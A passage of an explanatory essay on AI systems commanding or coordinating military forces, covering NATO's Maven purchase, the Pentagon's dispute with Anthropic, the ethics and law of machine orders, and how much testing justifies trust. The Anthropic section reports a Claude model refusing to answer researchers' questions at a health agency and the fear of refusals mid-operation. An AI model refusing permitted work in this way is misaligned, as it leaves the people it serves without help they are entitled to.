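| A's stock | 12 | −9 | 4 | 7 |
| B's stock | 3 | 8 | −6 | 5 |
| C's stock | −2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 5 | 22 |

Each ally then announces only the total of the parts it holds. The three totals add up to 22, the right answer, without any ally revealing its own stock.

Calculating with hidden data would help less with assigning targets. The coordinator has to know which batteries can still fire, and its instructions reveal some of that, since a battery that never gets a target has probably run out of ammunition. The method is also much slower than ordinary computing. And if allies can't see each other's images, they can't check them for tampering.

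### Less time to agree

Lin-Greenberg's other main worry is that AI will speed up war and leave allied governments less time to bargain. NATO faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when its analysts concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies could prepare an invasion in 14 days instead of 30. That cut the time NATO's governments had to decide on a response from a week to four days, so NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures themselves. A ballistic missile attack would leave no time for political consultation, so when NATO later developed a defence against such attacks, it considered letting lower-level commanders decide when to fire, under rules set in advance.

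Letting software assign the interceptors would take this arrangement one step further and force governments to settle some awkward questions early. A human commander can work with a vague agreement to "protect the population" and use tact when the interceptors run short. Software needs a ranking of whom to protect first, and if governments don't provide one, its assignments will in effect create one. An ally that would have tolerated a commander's hard choice might refuse to sign a document that puts its own troops last.

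Lin-Greenberg also expects allies to trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey, 13% of people in Japan said they trusted it, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. But the respondents were ordinary citizens, surveyed before chatbots became common, so the figures are weak evidence of how officers from those countries would behave in a shared headquarters today.

### NATO's version of Maven

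In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a release from NATO's communications agency, says NATO completed the purchase only six months after setting out the requirement. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that the allies were then arguing over American tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Political mistrust evidently did not stop NATO's operational headquarters from choosing American software.

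NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability in June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can use models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. The military communications association AFCEA reports in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the system has more than 10,000 users.

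Lin-Greenberg feared that alliances would divide into countries with military AI and countries without it. A shared system reduces this problem, because an ally with no AI industry gets the same tools at NATO headquarters as everyone else. But it also makes all of them depend on one American company.

NATO has also made some progress on sharing data. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who runs AI for the NATO team behind Maven, told AFCEA that a country can mark an image "not for targeting" and the software will keep it out of the targeting process, so staff no longer have to remember the restriction. This should make governments more willing to share, but it doesn't help with data they still withhold.

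The same tag could hide a reason not to strike. Suppose an ally's satellite image shows children in the yard of a building that appears as a barracks in an older image. If the ally has marked the new image "not for targeting", the officer choosing targets might see only the old one. The US strike on the school in Minab shows how much harm outdated information can do. NATO could avoid this by letting restricted images rule out a strike but not justify one, but Lubecke's description doesn't cover that case.

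He also told AFCEA that machines must talk directly to other machines and involve people only "when they have to". That fits Lin-Greenberg's prediction about speed, because national representatives can object only if someone pauses to consult them.

NATO has published less about whether AI could run operations by itself. On 28 November 2025, its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first wargame experiment with AI, called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases:

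1. Language models played a complete game without people. They told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes.
2. People and AI played together. The AI explained the rules well but was less accurate at carrying them out.
3. They played again after the organisers had rewritten the rules in a structured format. The AI followed them significantly better.

The centre gave no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The experiment also tested whether AI can follow the rules of a game, not whether Polish and Spanish officers would both accept its orders. But national caveats are rules too, and governments write them in ordinary prose. The third phase suggests that an AI coordinator would break fewer of them if each ally supplied its caveats in a form that software can check.

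Some NATO officers are still cautious about Maven. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that they were "at the foothills of understanding" what it could do for them.

### Owning every part

According to The New Indian Express, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, told a conference in New Delhi in March 2026 that an AI system's data, models, networks and hardware must all be under national control. Otherwise, he said, "the commander cannot have trust in the system".

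National control prevents a foreign government from switching the system off in a crisis, and a foreign company from deciding which district gets priority. It does much less to make the system accurate. The United States controlled every part of Patriot, and Patriot still misidentified a British jet and an American one. An army that owns a neural network outright may still be unable to explain the network's mistakes. Shinghal recognises this problem, since he also wants commanders to understand the algorithms and ask what information the system lacks.

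Meeting his condition would be expensive. The US contract for Maven now has a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion through 2029, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. If each of NATO's other 31 members spent that much, the total would be about $40 billion. Smaller forces would need less, but the figure is for software that a company had already developed. Few countries can make advanced computer chips, however much they spend.

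The systems would also have to work together. Linking every pair of 32 national systems would take 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 connections, compared with 32 if each country connected to a shared system. Each weak connection would make it more likely that two batteries fire at the same missile. But separate systems are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. NATO says it already has enough control. Colonel Arnel David, who directs its Maven team, told AFCEA that NATO owns all the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update.

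That should prevent Palantir from quietly changing the system during a war, but NATO might not be able to repair or improve the software for long without the company. Even with NATO in control, the Netherlands might be outvoted or overlooked when priorities are set.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has had a serious dispute with a supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

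In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He said that if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch.

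Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position more moderately, arguing that the military can't plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

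On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let it exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split:

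- **California, 27 August.** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) struck down one designation. The judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and had no real basis to think the company would sabotage its own model.
- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk.

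The difference is partly in the laws' wording. The first law covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", and the appeals court held that the second does not require bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The second designation is still in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that had favoured the government.

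The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. According to the website Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications". Such a ban would rule Claude out as an AI commander altogether. The California ruling mentions only the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, and neither clearly covers an AI that proposes plans for a person to approve.

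### What a supplier can control

Anthropic turned out not to have the power described in Michael's memo. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also can't see what the military asks Claude. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

Training gives a supplier a more lasting influence, because what the company taught the model to refuse or prefer stays in it after delivery. The appeals court relied on this point. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused during an operation. According to the California ruling, the agency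 was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

Testing might miss a refusal that happens only in rare conditions, though. In the twelve-missile example, an average of 2.4 missiles get through with a coordinator and 5.2 without one. If the coordinator refused to work on one night in twenty, the average would be:

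0.95 × 2.4 + 0.05 × 5.2 ≈ 2.5

On average, the city would still be far better off with the unreliable coordinator. But the refusals might come on the worst nights, when the orders are most extreme, and the crews might have forgotten how to manage without it. A restriction written into a contract is less of a problem, because the defenders know about it beforehand and can plan around it. It may also be informative, since the company that built a model often knows where it fails.

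The US government could pressure Anthropic in ways that most allies could not. It could exclude the company from defence work, and Hegseth threatened to use a law that compels companies to supply the military. A small country that objected to an American supplier's terms could do little except buy from someone else.

An ally could also lose its AI in a dispute it has no part in. Hegseth's original order barred every company that does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. If one of those companies had sold an ally an air-defence coordinator built on Claude, the company would have had to choose between that product and its US military business. The California court has since blocked the order. NATO is less exposed because its version of Maven can switch between models, but it has no substitute for Maven itself.

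## Is it right for a machine to order people into danger, and who answers for it?

Suppose the AI coordinating the city's defence tells one battery to keep its radar on. Some incoming missiles home in on radar, so the order will draw them towards this crew and away from the battery that protects a hospital. Five soldiers will probably die, and thirty patients will probably live. Most people would accept that a human general may give such an order, but some of them would object if a machine gave it, even if the machine had weighed the risks correctly.

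Sparrow and Henschke separate that objection from the fear that an AI general would waste lives, for example by sacrificing soldiers to clear the way for a more powerful robot. They treat this fear as a doubt about the AI's competence, which should fade if teams under AI command win battles and lose fewer people. Their other objections would apply even if the AI never wasted a life.

### Using soldiers as tools

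Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends, and never merely as means to our own purposes. Hiring a builder is fine because the builder can agree or refuse for his own reasons. It is hard to see how a machine could respect that ability in the people it directs, so an AI commander might treat soldiers as mere equipment.

Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders use soldiers for larger purposes too. A general who sends a brigade to hold a river may never have met any of its soldiers and think of them for most of the day as a symbol on a map.

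The reply is incomplete, because the general could respect the soldiers and the machine can't, though the people who installed it can. A government can decide how much danger the software may impose on a crew, for what purposes, and whether it must share the danger out. If ministers never discussed these questions, the radar crew could fairly complain that they had been treated as tools. The Kantian objection is therefore much stronger against an AI that sets its own value on soldiers' lives than against one that applies limits people have debated.

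### Power without reasons

Another objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Laws don't make citizens unfree in this way if they come from deliberation that takes account of the citizens' interests. Machines can't give and answer reasons as deliberation requires, so any power they hold may seem arbitrary.

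Sparrow and Henschke answer that soldiers are arguably already subject to their superiors' arbitrary power. They hope commanders treat soldiers in ways that could be justified to those soldiers, but accept that military necessity sometimes rules this out.

The premise about machines dates from 2023 and now looks weaker. A current language model can give a reason for an order, respond to an objection and change the plan, while generals usually don't do all of this for their lieutenants. But the reason the model gives may not be what produced the order, and nobody has time to discuss it in the middle of a raid.

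Superiors can dismiss a general, a court can try one, and a parliament can ask why a crew died. If people can inspect an AI's records, suspend it and overturn its priorities, its power is arguably less arbitrary than that of an unsupervised colonel. If only one country in a coalition can do these things, crews from the other countries can reasonably make the republican objection that they are subject to a power they cannot control.

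### What the arrangement expresses

Sparrow and Henschke find a third objection hard to dismiss. People are valuable in a way that machines are not, and putting them under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines are more important, or at least better. Generals also send people to their deaths, but generals are people themselves, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection.

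Civil aviation offers a partial answer. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed the system and the other obeyed a human air traffic controller. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller disagrees. Few people think this insults pilots, because they believe the machine has better information and a second or two matters.

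But the aircraft system protects everyone it instructs, while the order to the radar crew sacrifices some people for others. An AI that only assigned targets would be closer to the aviation case. If people object to the radar order in particular, it may be more because a machine is choosing who dies than because a machine is giving instructions.

### Did soldiers agree to this?

The reply to the Kantian and republican objections depends on soldiers' consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist. American recruits swear to obey the president and "the officers appointed over me", and software is not an officer. But enlistment is deliberately open-ended, and recruits also agree to use weapons not yet invented in wars nobody has foreseen. If an officer orders the crews to follow the AI's target assignments tonight, their consent plausibly covers that order.

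It is less plausible that soldiers consented to the danger when the AI decides on its own that one crew should draw fire, and no officer has considered the question. A recruit accepts the risk of death on the understanding, among other things, that the person giving the order knows what dying means and can be punished for giving it carelessly. A soldier also can't resign when the terms change, as an Amazon worker who hates the algorithm can, because leaving in the middle of a war is desertion.

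Conscripts did not consent to serve. Ukraine and Russia have both relied on them, and several NATO countries would do so in a large war. Human command over conscripts therefore needs a justification other than consent, perhaps that citizens owe their country a defence and that a legitimate government may organise it. This justification could extend to an AI commander if a legislature had openly approved one, but not as easily if the army had adopted it through a software update.

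Armed forces could solve much of the problem by telling recruits what an AI may order them to do and letting serving soldiers transfer out of units that use one. Without such steps, enlistment is a good justification for AI command only where an officer has adopted the AI's decisions as their own.

### The moral case for AI command

Sparrow and Henschke also think there can be a duty to put people under a machine's direction. Commanders owe it to their troops not to expose them to unnecessary risk. An AI can reduce that risk by helping to prevent friendly fire and by finding and ranking targets quickly, which gives the enemy fewer chances to fire. A country fighting for a just cause also has moral reasons to win, and these support such a duty if Sparrow and Henschke's prediction about minotaur teams is right.

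Suppose each missile in the twelve-missile example is heading for a different battery, and a hit kills a crew of five. If the batteries choose targets at random, each crew has a 43.7% chance of being hit, and about 26 soldiers die on average. With a coordinator, each crew's chance falls to 20%, and the average falls to 12 deaths. A government that refused the coordinator would have to explain why who gives the orders matters enough to justify about 14 more deaths on average.

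The example also narrows the gap between Kantian ethics and judging a decision by the number of deaths. Before the raid, no crew knows which missile will get through, and each crew is more likely to survive under the coordinator, so each could agree to use it for selfish reasons. It would be harder for all of them to agree to a rule that sent the same crew to draw fire every night.

But the argument compares AI command with chaos, and there are other options. Suppose an officer has to approve the coordinator's plan, and the delay lets one extra missile through, so that 3.4 missiles hit instead of 2.4. Approval then costs five lives a night. In return, the officer might catch a plan as bad as the one in the earlier example, which let 6.2 missiles through. If the officer catches every such plan, and *p* is the share of raids in which the AI produces one, approval saves lives when:

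2.4 + 3.8*p* > 3.4

So *p* must be above about 26%. A coordinator that failed that often would not be worth installing, so on these invented numbers the case for letting it give orders during a raid is strong. Waiting for approval of next week's plan loses no missiles, so the argument from saved lives gives no reason to skip approval there.

AI command may also do harm that casualty figures leave out. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town why he is there, and hearing that a computer told him to be. Henschke expects civilians would deeply distrust a force whose strategy came from an AI, even if the force obeyed every law of war. Neither offers data, and Sparrow adds that an AI that killed fewer civilians might win people over.

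Sparrow and Henschke conclude that a full assessment would have to resolve a conflict between Kantian intuitions and intuitions about consequences. They warn that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to tell people what to do will struggle to explain why machines should be allowed to kill people. One possible explanation is that a state owes its own soldiers a kind of care that it doesn't owe enemy soldiers, whom it may attack. This explanation would not cover civilians, who are at risk both from machines that give orders and from machines that kill.

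### Command responsibility

Sparrow says on the podcast that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. A person therefore has to be legally responsible for the orders a computer gives.

Soldiers who commit war crimes are responsible for them, and so are commanders who order them. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes that he or she never ordered. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has these main requirements for a military commander:

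1. The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, and the crime resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.
2. The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court, but customary international law contains a similar doctrine.

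Suppose the AI tells a crew to fire at a vehicle it has labelled as a missile launcher, and the vehicle is a bus full of refugees. The doctrine clearly applies to the crew members, because they are human subordinates of a human general. This makes an AI commander easier for the law to handle than a weapon that fires by itself. But the crew believed the label, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about the target usually isn't one. If the crew committed no crime, the general can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

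If there was a crime, the prosecutor would still have to show what the general should have known. A general who had read three reports of the software mistaking buses for launchers and left it running would be in trouble, but one who knew only that it was wrong in one case in a thousand might not be, because every commander uses people and weapons that sometimes fail. The third requirement depends on how much time the general had to act. If the crew fires eight seconds after the AI sends an instruction, the only reasonable measure may have been to switch the system off beforehand.

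States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, no court convicted anyone, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. An AI in the chain of command would not remove the state's responsibility, but holding the state responsible would do little to help a family that wanted to know who had made the decision.

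### When to refuse an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on a superior's orders can use those orders as a defence only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own risk, but the presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

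An instruction from software is probably not legally an order, since software holds no rank. But a general could order the crews to follow the AI's instructions. Refusing an instruction would then mean refusing the general's order, and the presumption that orders are lawful might in practice cover thousands of instructions that no person had read.

The duty to refuse works best when a soldier can tell from the order itself that it is criminal. Anyone can recognise that an order to shoot prisoners is illegal, but "Engage track 41" looks lawful whatever track 41 is. An attack on a military target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the crew can't judge this without knowing who is nearby and what the attack is for.

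Human orders can be just as uninformative. Artillery crews have often received only a set of coordinates, but they could assume that somebody trained in the law had reviewed the target, and they could radio back to ask. When the order comes from an AI, the crew may not know whether anyone has reviewed the target, and a fluent answer from the AI doesn't prove that anyone has.

Henschke thinks training can help. He suspects many officers once thought it impossible to teach soldiers the laws of war, which armies now do routinely. Armies could also teach soldiers when to question an AI. Sparrow adds that soldiers must practise without the AI, or they will lose the skills they need to check it. This training would help a crew that has a camera on the bus, but a crew that has only a track number would have no way to judge the AI's answer, even if it knew to question it.

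### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible. He started from the claim that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He then considered who that might be when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity:

- The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less they can predict or control what it does.
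- The commanding officer who sent it can't control its choices either. We could blame the officer anyway, as we do when a shell lands in the wrong place, but this gets less fair as the machine's choices depend less on the officer's orders.
- The machine can't suffer, so nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. The argument applies fairly directly to an AI commander, with the human crew as a fourth candidate for responsibility. The crew that fired on the bus did what the system told them and had no way of knowing better.

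The opposing view is that some human higher up is always responsible. Sparrow himself has moved part of the way towards it. With Henschke, he now suspects that the law will assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command, though that may not settle the moral question. They cite the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who argued in 2017 that commanders should be liable unless they keep reassessing an autonomous system and adjusting the limits on where and when it may act.

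The law can hold a person responsible for an AI's orders. Navies have long held captains responsible for ships that run aground while they are asleep, and captains accept this when they take command. This seems fair because a captain chooses the watch officers, sets their instructions and can overrule them. An officer whom headquarters ordered to use an AI, and who could neither inspect it nor turn it off, has none of these powers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

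An officer can answer for a decision without being guilty of a crime, by explaining it to the families, giving evidence to an inquiry or losing a command. These forms of responsibility can continue under an AI commander if one named officer accepts the role in advance and has the power to suspend the system. Criminal guilt is harder to preserve. A human commander who sent crews to fire at vehicles without caring whether they were buses could go to prison in many countries. An AI that gave the same orders would have no state of mind to prosecute, and everyone around it might have acted in good faith.

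AI command should be compared with the current system, in which armed forces do not always hold someone responsible. The Pentagon withdrew the only censure it had issued over the Vincennes, and more than seven months after the Minab strike it had still not published its report. Armed forces already avoid assigning blame when they want to, and "the software recommended it" would give them another way to avoid it.

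### American rules

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, concerns autonomy in weapons, so it does not cover an AI that orders a human crew to stay under fire. It is also looser than people often assume. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment, was a Pentagon official in 2023 when he told reporters that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

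In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text annually. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Software could not be a link in such a chain, though it could still write the orders that the individuals pass on. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not cover who answers for the death of a crew.

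In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The new text describes people as initiating actions now and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

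Two months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would legally require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a database of failures and near misses. In the case of the bus, an inquiry could use those records to find out what the system had based its label on. But Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain.

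### China, nuclear weapons and the UN

China reportedly forbids AI to lead its armed forces. This is the only national rule discussed here about command itself, and it would exclude an AI commander more clearly than anything in American policy. The evidence for the rule is mostly press coverage of the confined "virtual commander", and its aim seems to be to keep the Party in control rather than to protect soldiers. The rule may still allow software to write plans for an officer to sign.

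Governments have agreed most readily about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. These are political statements that a later leader could abandon. The Senate draft would turn part of the American commitment into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Under the draft, a president could make the decision alone, from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

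The latest UN talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Experts will also recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had supported a call to negotiate one. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

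The American and Russian delegations had already weakened the draft text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. They had a requirement removed that a person verify any target chosen by AI before a strike, and had the words "predictably" and "reliably" cut from the requirements for how systems must operate.

Restoring all of this would do little to help the radar crew. The table shows how much each rule would limit an AI that orders people into danger.

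| Rule | What it covers | Would it limit an AI that directs a human crew? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapon systems | Only where the AI is part of a weapon |
| US Senate draft, not yet law | Human responsibility for the use of force, and nuclear launch | Partly, when the crew is told to fire |
| China's reported ban | AI leading the armed forces | Yes, if China applies it to software that directs units |
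| Nuclear commitments | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN talks | Lethal autonomous weapons | Probably not, and no instrument exists yet |

An AI commander could satisfy the strictest rule about human control of weapons, because a human soldier could approve every shot while the AI decided which soldiers would be standing where the missiles land. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as part of the weapon would close some of this gap, but an order to hold a position or draw fire involves no targeting. Sparrow and Henschke want governments to consider whether a legal ban on minotaur teams, or on using them in certain roles, would be desirable or even feasible, but the Geneva mandate is for an instrument on weapons.

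## What would it take to build justified trust?

A crew that is legally allowed to follow an AI's instruction still has to decide whether it should. The decision depends on how likely the instruction is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is right. Let *W* be the harm from obeying a wrong instruction, and *R* the harm from refusing a right one. On average:

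- obeying costs (1 − *p*)*W*
- refusing costs *pR*

Obeying is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pR*, which means that:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*)

Suppose an AI tells a crew to fire at an object it has identified as a missile. The crew may shoot down an allied jet if the AI is wrong, or let a missile hit a city if the AI is right and they refuse. A commander who considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second should want the crew to fire only if the AI's instruction has more than a 10/11 chance (about 91%) of being right.

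Now suppose no friendly aircraft are flying, so a wrong instruction only wastes an interceptor, and letting a missile through would be ten times as bad. The threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, so the crew should follow an instruction that is 15% likely to be right, even though in the first case they should refuse one that is 85% likely to be right.

The two-thirds threshold in the earlier stag hunt comes from the same rule, because a battery that followed the plan by itself lost twice as much as one that wrongly ignored it.

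Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Crews who decide for themselves during a raid will probably give more weight to a missile heading for their own position than to one heading for a district they have never visited. A commander can set these weights beforehand, although allied governments may disagree about them.

*p* also depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. Suppose the software recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles.

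| | Quiet week | Heavy raid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles | 10 | 200 |
| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 20 |
| Right instructions to fire | 9.9 | 198 |
| Wrong instructions to fire | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an instruction to fire is right | 50% | 99.9% |

The same software scores far above the 91% threshold in the raid and far below it in the quiet week. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced conditions closer to the quiet week, with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. A crew who knew only that the software was "99% accurate" could not tell which of the two situations they were in.

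### What 300 clean trials can show

Testers could try to estimate *p* by running the AI through many exercises and counting its serious errors, but a good system may make none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this case. If a complication has never occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

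The rule follows from asking how often a faulty system would pass. If the AI makes a serious error in 1% of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through 300 without one is:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

It takes about 300 trials without a serious error to rule out a serious error rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an AI that sends 40 instructions a night would still make at least one serious error on about one night in three.

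Combining the two rules gives the number of clean trials that would justify obeying.

| How many times worse it is to obey a wrong instruction than to refuse a right one | How likely the instruction must be to be right | Clean trials required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 32 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 302 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,998 |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has testers choose, before the test begins, the highest error rate they will tolerate. If the test can't rule out a higher rate, the claim stays "unresolved", which is not the same as safe. Each result applies only to the version and conditions tested, so testers may have to start again after a software update.

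The upper limit is higher than the best estimate of the error rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when they go into a later decision. Suppose obeying a wrong instruction is 200 times as bad as refusing a right one, so the crew should obey only if the error rate is below about 0.5%. After 300 trials without an error, the upper limit of 1% suggests that they should refuse. But if the testers started out treating every error rate as equally likely, their average estimate would now be 1/302, or about 0.33%, and the crew should obey. The paper also recommends using what the testers already know, such as how often an earlier version failed.

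All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real war, and military exercises usually fall short on both. A team might write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times with small changes. If the AI gets all 30 versions of each scenario right for the same reason, the team has in effect run ten trials rather than 300, and the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more careful method for estimating the chance of meeting a kind of failure that no test has yet revealed. Testers can stop when that chance is low enough. The simplest version assumes that every test case is a random draw from the same pool, but an enemy looking for a weakness doesn't choose attacks at random.

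### Parnas and the Star Wars software

The best-known argument that no amount of testing could be enough is about a missile shield. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined the panel advising on its battle-management computing and resigned in June 1985. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. He gave these reasons, among others:

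- It would have to tell missiles from decoys when the enemy could change the features of both on the day of battle.
- It would run on a damaged network, and nobody could predict which parts would survive.
- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war.
- The war would be over so quickly that people would have almost no chance to step in and none to correct the program.

The last reason matters a lot because programmers usually make software reliable by fixing it while it is in use. Parnas recalled that helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and that trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

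He also explained why passing a test proves less about software than about a bridge. Engineers can infer a good deal from testing a bridge with a few loads, because a slightly heavier truck bends it only slightly more, whereas a slightly different input can send a program down a completely different path.

Parnas expected little help from AI, which in 1985 often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. He found these even harder to predict than ordinary software. He also rejected mathematical proofs of correctness, because they worked only for very small programs and because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a specification they trusted for an attack they had never seen.

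Computer-checked proofs now cover far larger programs than they once did, so program size is mostly no longer a limit, but specification is still a problem. Engineers could prove that a coordinator never assigns more interceptors than a battery has, but before they could prove that it will "defend the city", somebody would have to define exactly what that means against every possible attack.

### Replies to Parnas

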